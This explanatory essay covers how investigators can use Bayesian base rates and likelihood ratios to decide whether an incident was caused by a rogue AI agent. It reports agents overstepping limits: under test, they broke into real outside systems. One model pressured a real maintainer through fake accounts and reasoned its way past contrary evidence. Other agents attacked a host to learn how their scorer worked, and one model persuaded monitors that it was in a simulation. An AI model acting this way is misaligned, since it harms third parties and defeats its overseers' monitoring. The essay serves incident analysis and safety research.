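# Deciding whether an incident was caused by rogue AI: base rates, error costs and evidence thresholds

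## What has to be decided, and the two ways to be wrong

Incident attribution means establishing who or what caused a breach, an outage or an accident. For most of the history of computing, the suspects were faulty machines and human intruders. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools over many steps, such as running code or sending network requests, are now a third possibility. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a Georgetown University study, describes agents being trained or tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that reached outsiders' computer systems although nobody had told them to. A rogue AI incident is harmful or unauthorised activity that an AI agent carries out without a human directing it to. Most incidents still have more ordinary causes, so rogue AI is probably the wrong explanation for a new one, but it is sometimes right,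 and mistakes in either direction have serious consequences.

An engineer at a freight company finds one morning that a server sent 40 gigabytes of data overnight, without authorisation, to an internet address nobody recognises. The server holds customer records and runs an AI agent that the company uses to reconcile shipping manifests. (The company is imaginary, and all its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, not to serve as estimates.) The company has to make some decisions within the hour, such as whether to cut the server off. It can take weeks to decide whether to suspend the agent, whom to notify, what to tell customers and what to repair. Nearly all of these decisions depend on what sent the data.

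Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI reports that on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking skills, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team traced them to the agents under test, some of which had been acting against real people and organisations. Unlike the freight company, the institute had an obvious place to look, because it knew it was running capable agents with open internet access and some safety filters off.

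### The rival explanations

The engineer's list of suspects has five entries.

- A fault or misconfiguration. A backup job points at the wrong address, say, and has been doing so since the last update.
- A human intruder working with conventional tools.
- A human intruder using AI agents. A person picks the target and the agents do most of the work, as in a 2025 operation that Anthropic partly disrupted and that the online essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* recounts.
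- An AI agent overstepping its task. The manifest agent cannot open a file, finds a conversion service on the internet, and uploads the whole customer database to it. The agent might equally be somebody else's, let loose on a job that had nothing to do with freight.
- An AI agent pursuing a goal of its own, meaning an outcome that no user or developer set. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes a version of this among its warning signs under the name goal misgeneralisation: the system competently pursues an unintended objective that happened to succeed in training.

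The fault and both kinds of human intruder are ordinary explanations, whether or not AI tools were involved. The two explanations in which an agent acts without direction count as rogue AI incidents.

An incident can have more than one explanation. In four cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models were doing hacking exercises and had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models reached real systems. The fault made the trespass possible, but no human directed it, so these were rogue AI incidents. The label "misconfiguration" is best kept for cases where the fault alone would have produced the traffic.

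A harder problem is that different suspects can leave the same traces. A diary entry on one of the 2026 intrusions, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, says that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, "human or model", but the techniques were not. Speed may well help distinguish a person at a keyboard from an agent. It is much less useful for distinguishing an agent that a criminal launched from one that nobody told to attack, because the difference is in their instructions, which the victim does not have. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this an attribution gap: the affected service can observe the harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the model's vendor or the account behind the agent. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident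 disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company, it still referred to an "attacker" with an unknown model. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's own, and PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reported that no human hacker or foreign adversary was behind them.

### Who acted, and why

Actor attribution is the finding of who or what carried out the actions. A causal explanation is the finding of why: a badly set task, a wrong belief, a goal of the agent's own. People run these together constantly, and the evidence for one can be excellent while the evidence for the other is thin. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated 18 incidents on both. (Their profile also covers the setting, from live deployment to controlled simulation, and how independent the source is.) Some of their ratings:

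| Incident | Confidence that an autonomous agent acted | Confidence in the stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | High | Medium, contested |
| Anthropic's four hacking-exercise cases | High | Medium, revised |
| Unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's tests | High | Medium |
| OpenAI agent that used a leaked key and fabricated data | High | Low |
| Pricing agents that colluded in economic experiments | High | High |
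| Blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer | Low | Low |

The full set has sixteen rows, some of which group several incidents. Confidence in the actor is high in thirteen rows, but confidence in the cause is high in only one, the pricing experiments. The coding rule allows a "high" rating for cause only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration, and these are scarce outside a laboratory. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim's forensic team inferred that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR, an outside evaluator, had access to the transcripts, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

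The study took only publicly documented incidents with a primary source and excluded human-directed misuse, so most of its cases came from a developer or evaluator who already knew whose agent it was. Its many high ratings therefore don't prove that identifying the actor is the easy part. The freight company's position looks more like the last row of the table, where the agent was out in the world, its operator was anonymous at first, and the main source was the victim. That row has the lowest ratings on both counts.

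The causal explanation for an incident can also change while the attribution stays the same. Nobody ever doubted that Anthropic's models had carried out the actions in the incidents it reported in July 2026. The report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (one in which a system's behaviour departs from what its developers or users intend), partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards that convenient answer.

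*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) shows how much a full answer to "why" has to cover. It traces a chain from system factors, such as training and design choices, through contextual factors, such as the agent's inputs, to errors in what the agent observed, understood, decided and did. Testing even one link takes work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is an entire inquiry into the UK incident, conducted after the actor was no longer in doubt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model called the people involved "personas", which suggested a fairly forgiving explanation, that it had mistaken real people for fictional characters in the exercise.

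To check this, the researchers restarted the model from a summary of earlier work, in a simulated copy of the scene, after inserting up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four edits in place, Mythos 5, when asked directly, answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. So ignorance about the maintainer cannot be the whole cause. The results fit what Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets the task continue, but they could not say what in the training produced it.

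### "Rogue" without a mind

Classifying an incident as rogue does not require a view on whether the system meant any harm. It depends on whether an agent carried out the activity and whether a human directed it to, and in principle investigators can answer both questions from logs and instructions. Lemieux and Abouzeid chose the word "deviant" for the same reason. The systems departed from their training, rules and constraints, and one can study that departure "without attributing a mind". When they write that an agent "believed" something, they are reporting the content of its reasoning trace.

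An AI's motive has to be judged separately from its behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the standards of evidence in misalignment research, that the same behaviour can come from ambiguous instructions, role-playing, a trained habit of finishing the task, or a genuine internal goal. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown. Some readers took this for self-preservation, but later work traced much of it to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that claims about intent need causal evidence from experiments that change one thing and observe the effect, and that without it, researchers should only describe what the model did.

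The engineer can call the event a rogue AI incident and suspend the agent after establishing that the agent sent the data and that nobody told it to. That is easier than determining whether the agent overstepped its task or had a goal of its own, a very hard causal question that the company may never settle. But the company can't repair whatever produced the behaviour until it knows the cause.

### The two errors

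Missed attribution means accepting an ordinary explanation for an incident that rogue AI caused. False attribution means blaming rogue AI for an incident that had an ordinary cause. In the freight company's case:

| | The company concludes "ordinary cause" | The company concludes "rogue AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A fault or a human intruder sent the data | Correct | False attribution: the company shuts down its agent, and the intruder still has the password |
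| An undirected AI agent sent the data | Missed attribution: the company changes its passwords, and the agent keeps running | Correct |

The company could make other errors, such as mistaking an intruder for a broken backup job, which is serious but has no bearing on AI, or identifying the right agent but fixing the wrong cause.

The company often doesn't have to reach a verdict, although the table makes it look as if it must. Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that waiting for proof is reckless when missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, as when calls for more evidence delayed tobacco regulation for years. They reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but not presenting the matter as settled. That seems right, and it means the engineer can unplug the server's network cable on a suspicion far too weak to justify a press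 release blaming rogue AI. The probability of rogue AI needed to justify a given response depends on how much harm each error would do, and a short formula expresses this relation.

Missed attribution may matter most for early takeover attempts, meaning attempts by AI systems to gain control that people could not win back. Many people hope that the first such attempt will fail and serve as a warning shot, an event bad enough to move governments but mild enough to survive. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what such an event would need in order to work, including that people perceive AI as the cause. The opening moves of an attempt, such as collecting credentials and copying data out, could look like ordinary theft in a company's logs, and a failed attempt recorded as theft would not serve as a warning. Because the essay's criterion is perception, a false attribution to AI could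 rouse people just as well until somebody checked it. There may also be few chances for a warning. An older forum post, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, argues that few systems would be both capable enough to frighten people and weak enough to fail, and that those few would probably bide their time. Even if people recognize a warning, they may not respond. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, complains that earlier signs met with "a collective shrug".

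### From evidence to a probability

The standard tool for turning clues into a probability is Bayes' rule. Its most convenient form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of an explanation before anyone weighs the evidence from the incident, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Odds compare the probability that an explanation is true with the probability that it is false, so odds of 1 to 9 mean a probability of one in ten. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

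Suppose a car will not start, and that the cause is a flat battery nine times in ten and a failed starter motor one time in ten. The prior odds of a failed starter are then 1 to 9. The driver tries the headlights and they shine at full strength. That would happen 90 per cent of the time with a failed starter but only 5 per cent of the time with a flat battery, so the likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so the probability of a failed starter has risen from one in ten to two in three.

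A clue that both explanations predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds between them, however striking it looks. In the UK case, for example, the maintainer's project included a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a human who uses such assistants would explain the file equally well.

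With five explanations, the engineer multiplies the prior of each by the probability of the evidence under it, then rescales the five results so that they add up to one. The engineer can group the ordinary explanations together, but the probability of a clue under "ordinary cause" is then an average over the fault and the two kinds of intruder, weighted by how likely each is given that the cause was ordinary. For example, a transfer that begins at exactly one o'clock is what a misdirected backup job would produce and is less typical of a burglar. If the engineer checks the backup jobs and rules them out, the clue becomes less probable under the remaining ordinary explanations, and the engineer must recalculate its likelihood ratio.

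The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If only one silent car in a thousand had a bad starter, the same bright headlights would give odds of 18 to 999 for a bad starter, a probability below 2 per cent.

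## Setting the starting probability from base rates

The freight company's engineer can estimate a prior from how often each cause has produced alerts like this one. Suppose a security firm that serves many similar companies has traced 1,000 such alerts to their causes. In each, a server that also ran an AI agent sent a large amount of data overnight to an address nobody recognised. Faults caused 900 of the alerts, human intruders (with or without AI tools) caused 95, and AI agents acting without direction caused 5. The prior for rogue AI is therefore 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 per cent, and the prior odds are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199.

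With a record like that, setting the prior is quick. Few people have such a record, because agents are new and investigators have traced few incidents to them, so most will have to estimate the 5. Skipping the estimate and judging by how much the incident looks like the work of an AI leads to serious errors when the cause is rare, as people who build alarms for computer networks found out some time ago.

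### Why most alarms for rare events are false

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network and raises an alarm when activity looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson worked out how good such a system has to be before its alarms are worth answering. His example is a small installation with a few tens of workstations, which produces 1,000,000 log records and has two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so about 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002 per cent.

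Suppose this installation had a detector that flagged every record belonging to an intrusion and only one in 100,000 of the other records. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 100,000, higher than most investigators will ever see. The prior odds are about 1 to 50,000, and multiplying them by 100,000 gives odds of about 2 to 1 that a flagged record belongs to an intrusion, so about a third of the alarms would still be false.

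| Share of intrusive records flagged | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Readers can check the bottom row by counting. If each event consists of ten records, the installation has 100,000 events a day, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms alongside two real ones. The table also shows that catching more intrusions hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. That share depends almost entirely on how rarely the detector flags innocent activity, because there is so much of it. Based on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, Axelsson expected most people to lose faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false.

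Axelsson's inputs are assumptions, and he acknowledges that real figures for attempted intrusions were hard to get. He also acknowledges that the example fits some detectors less well, such as those that look for a stolen identity, because the intruder may leave more than ten records. But the conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the inputs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper, makes the same point about users instead of records: even when a good system flags someone, that person may still be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker.

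The absence of alarms also misleads people. In Axelsson's installation, almost nothing is an intrusion, so the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector. If a company's monitoring has never reported a rogue agent, and the company has never had reason to doubt the monitoring, it has learned very little about whether the monitoring works.

Something similar happens on a much larger scale with AI agents. After the break-ins during its hacking exercises, Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew of, in seven runs, and nothing else as severe. So about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million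 held a serious incident. The first pass was meant to flag transcripts broadly, but anyone who had treated a flag as a sign of a rogue agent would have been wrong almost every time.

The engineer has one advantage over Axelsson's security officer. All 1,000 of the security firm's cases were alerts, so the 0.5 per cent already reflects the alert. Treating the alert as further evidence would wrongly count it twice.

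### Estimating the AI share from exposure

Someone without a record to count from can build the expected number of rogue AI incidents out of its parts:

expected incidents = agent runs × chance of an unauthorised act per run × chance that containment fails

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. Containment means the safeguards that should stop an unauthorised act from reaching anything that matters, such as network blocks, limited permissions and monitors that can halt the agent. Suppose the security firm's clients made 10 million agent runs over the period that produced the 1,000 alerts. Suppose also that an agent did something unauthorised in 1 run in 100,000, and that containment failed in 1 in 20 of those cases. That makes 100 unauthorised acts and 5 escapes, which matches the firm's record.

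To get a prior, the engineer divides the expected number of AI incidents by the number of alerts from every cause, here 5 / (5 + 995), or 0.5%. A company with many badly configured backup jobs therefore has a lower AI prior than a company with few, even if their agents behave equally well, because more of its alerts have ordinary causes.

The containment figure should be the chance that the barrier fails while an agent is trying to get past it, which may be much higher than the barrier's record with ordinary traffic suggests. One flaw can also let many runs through. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers six runs in which a model broke into real systems, and four of those attacked the same company, whose name happened to match that of the exercise's fictional target. Incidents like these cluster, so an average of five a year might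 mean a dozen in one month and then none for a long while.

A company can count its own agents' runs and test its own network blocks. The chance of an unauthorised act per run is much harder to estimate, because published accounts of rogue agents seldom include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Ten runs in 122

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking practice. The institute ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute catalogued 19 such actions.

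| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

It would be a serious mistake to put 8 per cent into the exposure formula for a company's manifest agent, which does routine work and has not been asked to break into anything. The institute told its agents to hack, gave them open internet access so that they could fetch tools, and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity in public products. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This probably pushed it towards forbidden ones, although some agents misbehaved with correct instructions as well. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed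 the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do with the internet access.

The ten runs weren't independent either. UK AISI traces the actions mainly to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found these messages. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions began with an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. If the first agent had solved its task quickly, several of the other nine runs might have been uneventful.

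A less obvious problem is that the denominator of 122 runs covers only the evaluation that raised concern. The institute has run many other evaluations, and after the incident it began auditing the older ones for behaviour it might have missed. Until someone adds the runs from these evaluations to the count, 8 per cent is only the rate in an evaluation that drew attention because its rate was high.

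Anthropic's figures show how much difference this can make. Anthropic also gave a denominator, although Lemieux and Abouzeid credit only the UK institute with one. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found break-ins in six, or 0.004 per cent. That is about 2,000 times lower than the British figure, even though both sets of runs were hacking exercises without the usual filters. But Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, while the UK institute also counted lesser acts, such as registering accounts with outside services. A hurried review of 141,006 transcripts will also miss more than an examination of 122.

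Rates from experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour are higher still. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of its own incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. These rates are useful for comparing models and for studying why a model attacks, as Järviniemi and colleagues later did with Mythos 5, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent will find itself in those circumstances.

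The freight example gives a rough check on any candidate rate. At 8 per cent, the 10 million runs by the security firm's clients would have produced 800,000 unauthorised acts and, with containment failing 1 time in 20, 40,000 escapes. The clients had 1,000 alerts in total. Either nearly all the escapes went unnoticed or the rate is too high by a factor of thousands, and the second is much more plausible.

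### Why the place matters

Most of the known cases come from places where people build or test AI. Only one case in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table, the blog post attacking a software maintainer, involves a publicly deployed agent. Some of that pattern is due to where people look, since developers keep transcripts and outsiders mostly don't. But the exposure formula suggests that much of it is real. A cluster that trains agents runs a huge number of them, often on very hard tasks and without the filters that customers get. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

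Here is the same alert in three places, again with invented numbers:

| | A bank with a few agents | The security firm's clients | A cluster that trains agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chance of an unauthorised act per run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that containment fails | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Expected rogue AI incidents | 0.5 | 5 | 200 |
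| Alerts with ordinary causes | 995 | 995 | 995 |
| Prior for rogue AI | 0.05% | 0.5% | 17% |

An engineer at the bank can reasonably spend the first hour checking backup jobs and stolen passwords, but an engineer at the training cluster who did only that would be ignoring a one-in-six chance that a rogue AI was responsible. After the UK institute's alarm, the people running the evaluation were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. That was the right first step there, though it would have been an odd one at most banks.

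A company that runs no agents still shouldn't set its prior to zero, because other people's agents can reach it, as OpenAI's reached Hugging Face. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In principle, the number of runs in the formula should include runs by every agent that could reach the company's systems. The company can't count those, so it has good reason to treat the result as rough.

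### Human intruders, with and without AI

The exposure formula covers only one side of the comparison. The other side consists of faults and human intruders. A company's own repair tickets are probably the best source for faults, but intrusions are harder to estimate. Axelsson's figure of two attempts a day was a guess about a small site in 2000, and most of those attempts presumably failed. For an alert like the engineer's, a company can get a better estimate by counting the past alerts that turned out to be break-ins.

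People who use AI to help carry out attacks are a growing part of that count. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by how much the AI contributed and how much harm could follow. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, though they say better detection may explain some of the rise.

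Most of these people used the model to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine per cent had it help develop tools, usually malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network (lateral movement). So most victims would have seen a human intruder with unusually good software, and only a few would have seen anything like an AI agent at work.

The 832 accounts can't serve as a base rate, because they include only those of one company's bans that had enough detail to analyse, and they count accounts rather than break-ins. They do help rank the explanations. One developer found hundreds of people directing its models towards attacks in a year, while its search of 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training found seven runs in which a model broke into outside systems without being directed to. The two searches covered different populations, and OpenAI's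 hundred-odd notifications suggest that the gap is narrower than these numbers imply. Still, for a company with no close connection to an AI laboratory, the prior should be higher for a person using an agent than for an agent acting on its own initiative.

### Cases missing from the count

Any record of causes leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and incidents that someone noticed but didn't disclose. Both gaps are large for AI agents. Anthropic's first report described Claude models breaking into three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic's first scan also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model insisted that everything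 was simulated and the monitors accepted this.

OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found about 17,000 agent posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's reply that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. California has since sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, and YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has tested that number, but if it is roughly right, many such episodes are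 missing from the public record.

Catalogues of incidents have the same gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 21 from documents that Anthropic published alongside its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked not to be named. The sevenfold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reflects how much each company publishes, not how often its agents misbehave. METR notes that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. It also notes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, since none of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that did so would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

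Publicity also distorts the count in the opposite direction, because ordinary faults, such as a backup job pointed at the wrong address, are rarely publicized. Published incidents therefore understate the number of rogue AI incidents but greatly overstate their share of all incidents, which is the figure the prior should reflect.

The engineer only has to correct the prior for agent-caused incidents that the security firm wrongly counted among its 995 "ordinary" cases. Rogue agents that never trigger an alert matter a great deal to society, but they don't affect the prior for an alert that has already gone off. If the firm recognised only half of the AI cases, the true number is 10 in 1,000 and the prior is 1 per cent. If it recognised one in ten, the prior is 5 per cent. The firm could roughly estimate how many it missed by reopening a random sample of closed cases, ideally with investigators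 who know what an agent's traces look like. In the running example, the 5 is the figure after any such correction.

### Choosing the class

Suppose the security firm also has 9,000 alerts from servers that ran no agent, and that it traced one of them to a stranger's agent. If it counts all 10,000 alerts, the prior for rogue AI is 6 in 10,000, or 0.06 per cent, about an eighth of the engineer's figure. Both counts are correct, because any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event determines which class to use. This is called the reference class problem. In Anthropic's reports, the rate of break-ins is one run in about 23,500 if the class is hacking exercises with possible internet access, and one in about 69 million if the class is everything in the wider scan.

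The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower class contains cases more like the one at hand, but fewer of them. The class of freight companies with this exact agent and server might contain only the incident under investigation. For the engineer, "servers that run an agent" is a sensible class, because the presence of an agent affects how likely it is that an agent was responsible, and 1,000 cases are enough to estimate a rate. The engineer can't then count the agent's presence again as evidence, because the starting probability already reflects it.

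No rule fully settles which reference class to use, so it helps to choose one before examining the incident closely, when the engineer is less tempted to pick a class that gives the expected answer. If two classes seem equally defensible, the engineer can do the analysis with each prior and see whether the decisions differ, which they often won't.

### When nobody has seen a case yet

A company may have traced all its past alerts and found that none came from a rogue agent. Setting the prior to zero would still be a serious mistake, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so no later evidence, however strong, could raise the probability.

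The usual remedy is a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n trials in which an event happened s times, Laplace's rule puts the chance of its happening on the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no cases in n trials, the rule gives 1/(n + 2). The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every value of the chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any trials. If the true chance is p, the probability of n trials without a case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of all values of p, weighted by that probability, is 1/(n + 2).

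The five models that showed no misbehaviour in the UK evaluation had 44 runs between them. Laplace's rule therefore gives a probability of 1/46, or about 2 per cent, that the next run under the same conditions will show misbehaviour. A nonzero estimate is reasonable because 44 runs is a small sample. If the true rate were 5 per cent, 44 clean runs in a row would still happen about one time in ten.

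This calculation pools five models as though they shared one rate, which they may not. Laplace's rule assumes that the chance is the same on every trial and that the trials are independent, and for AI agents the first assumption is usually false. Say the freight company has investigated 298 alerts over ten years and never found a rogue agent. The rule gives 1/300, or 0.33 per cent. But the company installed its agent only eight months ago, and for most of those ten years no agent anywhere was capable of going rogue, so the older alerts are poor evidence of the current rate. Only 28 alerts date from the last eight months, and on those alone the rule gives 1/30, or 3.3 per cent. Developers release more capable models every few weeks, so the true rate may be rising even within those eight months.

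With so few relevant alerts, the 3.3 per cent comes mainly from Laplace's starting assumption that a rate of 90 per cent is as plausible as a rate of 1 per cent, which is unrealistic for rogue agents. The security firm's larger record is a better guide. Applying Laplace's rule to its 1,000 cases gives 6/1,002, or 0.6 per cent. This is close to the plain count of 0.5 per cent because the starting assumption has little effect on a sample that large. The engineer therefore keeps the prior at 0.5 per cent.

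## Weighing the evidence in a particular incident

The engineer now has a prior of 0.5 per cent and evidence from the server to weigh. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation, and people tend to estimate this only for the explanation they have in mind. A rogue agent could well have moved 40 gigabytes in the middle of the night, but backup jobs run at night too, so the timing hardly helps to distinguish between them.

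Claude Mythos 5, the model at the centre of the UK incident, made this mistake repeatedly. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the software maintainer it had attacked was a real person, it often answered that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for this answer. The most common, found in 90 per cent of responses, was the CLAUDE.md file, which fits a human developer just as well. In one response, Mythos 5 argued that real developers rarely advertise their AI assistants, while exercise designers plant such files as bait. Comparing these two likelihoods is the right approach, but Mythos 5 greatly underestimated the one for real developers.

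Mythos 5 also became more confident that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. To check whether the evidence supported this, the researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 5, the results of Mythos 5's tool calls in 25 runs, without its reasoning. They told Opus 5 to set aside prior probabilities and judge only the likelihood ratio between a maintainer connected to the exercise and one who was not. Opus 5 found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, evidence for a connection in 1, and no evidence either way in 6. Opus 5 is an imperfect judge, since it gave some of the same invalid reasons as Mythos 5 when the researchers questioned it directly. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that Mythos 5 was simply following the evidence.

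The instruction to set priors aside is also useful for human investigators. Someone who thinks rogue AI is unlikely may discount every piece of evidence for that reason and then multiply by a low prior, which counts the base rate twice.

The researchers also told Opus 5 to treat the absence of something as evidence only if one explanation clearly predicted its presence. Suppose the freight company scans its server and finds no malware. If the scanner would find malware in four intrusions out of ten, a clean scan has a probability of 0.6 if an intruder was responsible and about 1 if an AI agent was. The clean scan favors the AI agent by a ratio of only 1.7, because many intruders log in with a stolen password.

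### Machine speed

Speed is the clue that most readily makes people think of AI, but the best-documented example comes from a campaign that humans directed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation against about 30 organisations, which succeeded in a handful of cases, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to do 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than anyone could work by hand.

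People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. These decisions took them little time. In one example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to twenty minutes.

Suppose the probability of sustained activity at this speed is 0.8 if an agent acts on its own initiative, 0.8 if a person directs the agent, and 0.001 if a person works by hand. (These numbers, like the freight company's, are invented.) Observing such activity multiplies the odds of an undirected agent over an unaided person by 800, but doesn't change the odds of an undirected agent over a directed one.

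Even the figure of 800 needs careful interpretation, because a fast burst of requests is weak evidence of AI by itself. Port scanners and password crackers have outpaced human typists for decades, and the spies' AI agents mostly ran ordinary open-source tools of this kind. Speed is stronger evidence at steps that require reading a result and choosing what to do next.

Other clues might distinguish a directed agent from an undirected one. In the espionage campaign, a victim's logs might have shown activity stopping whenever a person had to approve the next step. But agents also pause for slow tools and usage limits, and an operator can give approval in advance. What the intruder took may be stronger evidence. Claude sorted the data stolen in the espionage campaign by intelligence value, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were after information about their own test. A criminal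 with freight records would presumably try to sell them, while a manifest agent would more likely be trying to finish its reconciliation.

The most direct evidence is the agent's instructions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, found that investigators can often trace an agent's use of a tool back through its reasoning to the user's request. It grades each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. In the espionage case, Anthropic could see that the operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests, while the victims could see only the break-ins.

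### The freight company's two clues

The engineer's first clue is timing. The transfer set off a series of alerts during the night, at times when the manifest agent was using its tools. (Researchers at Alibaba used a similar match to trace firewall alerts to ROME, an agent they were training.) If an AI agent sent the data, such a match is very likely, say 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 allowing for gaps in the log and for the possibility that the agent was somebody else's. The manifest agent was active for about a twentieth of the night, so an intruder whose timing was unrelated to the agent's would match it by chance with a probability of 0.05. The engineer sets the probability higher for a fault, at 0.1, because scheduled jobs and the agent both tend to start on the hour.

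The second clue turns up later that morning. Someone or something has used login details stolen from the server to enter a supplier's system. Human intruders often do this, so the engineer puts the probability of seeing this clue at 0.5 if the intruder is human. The engineer puts it at 0.3 for an agent, because agents have done similar things. In the UK tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that it had found in public. A misdirected backup job does not log in to a supplier's system, so the engineer gives that explanation only 0.001, to allow for a coincidence.

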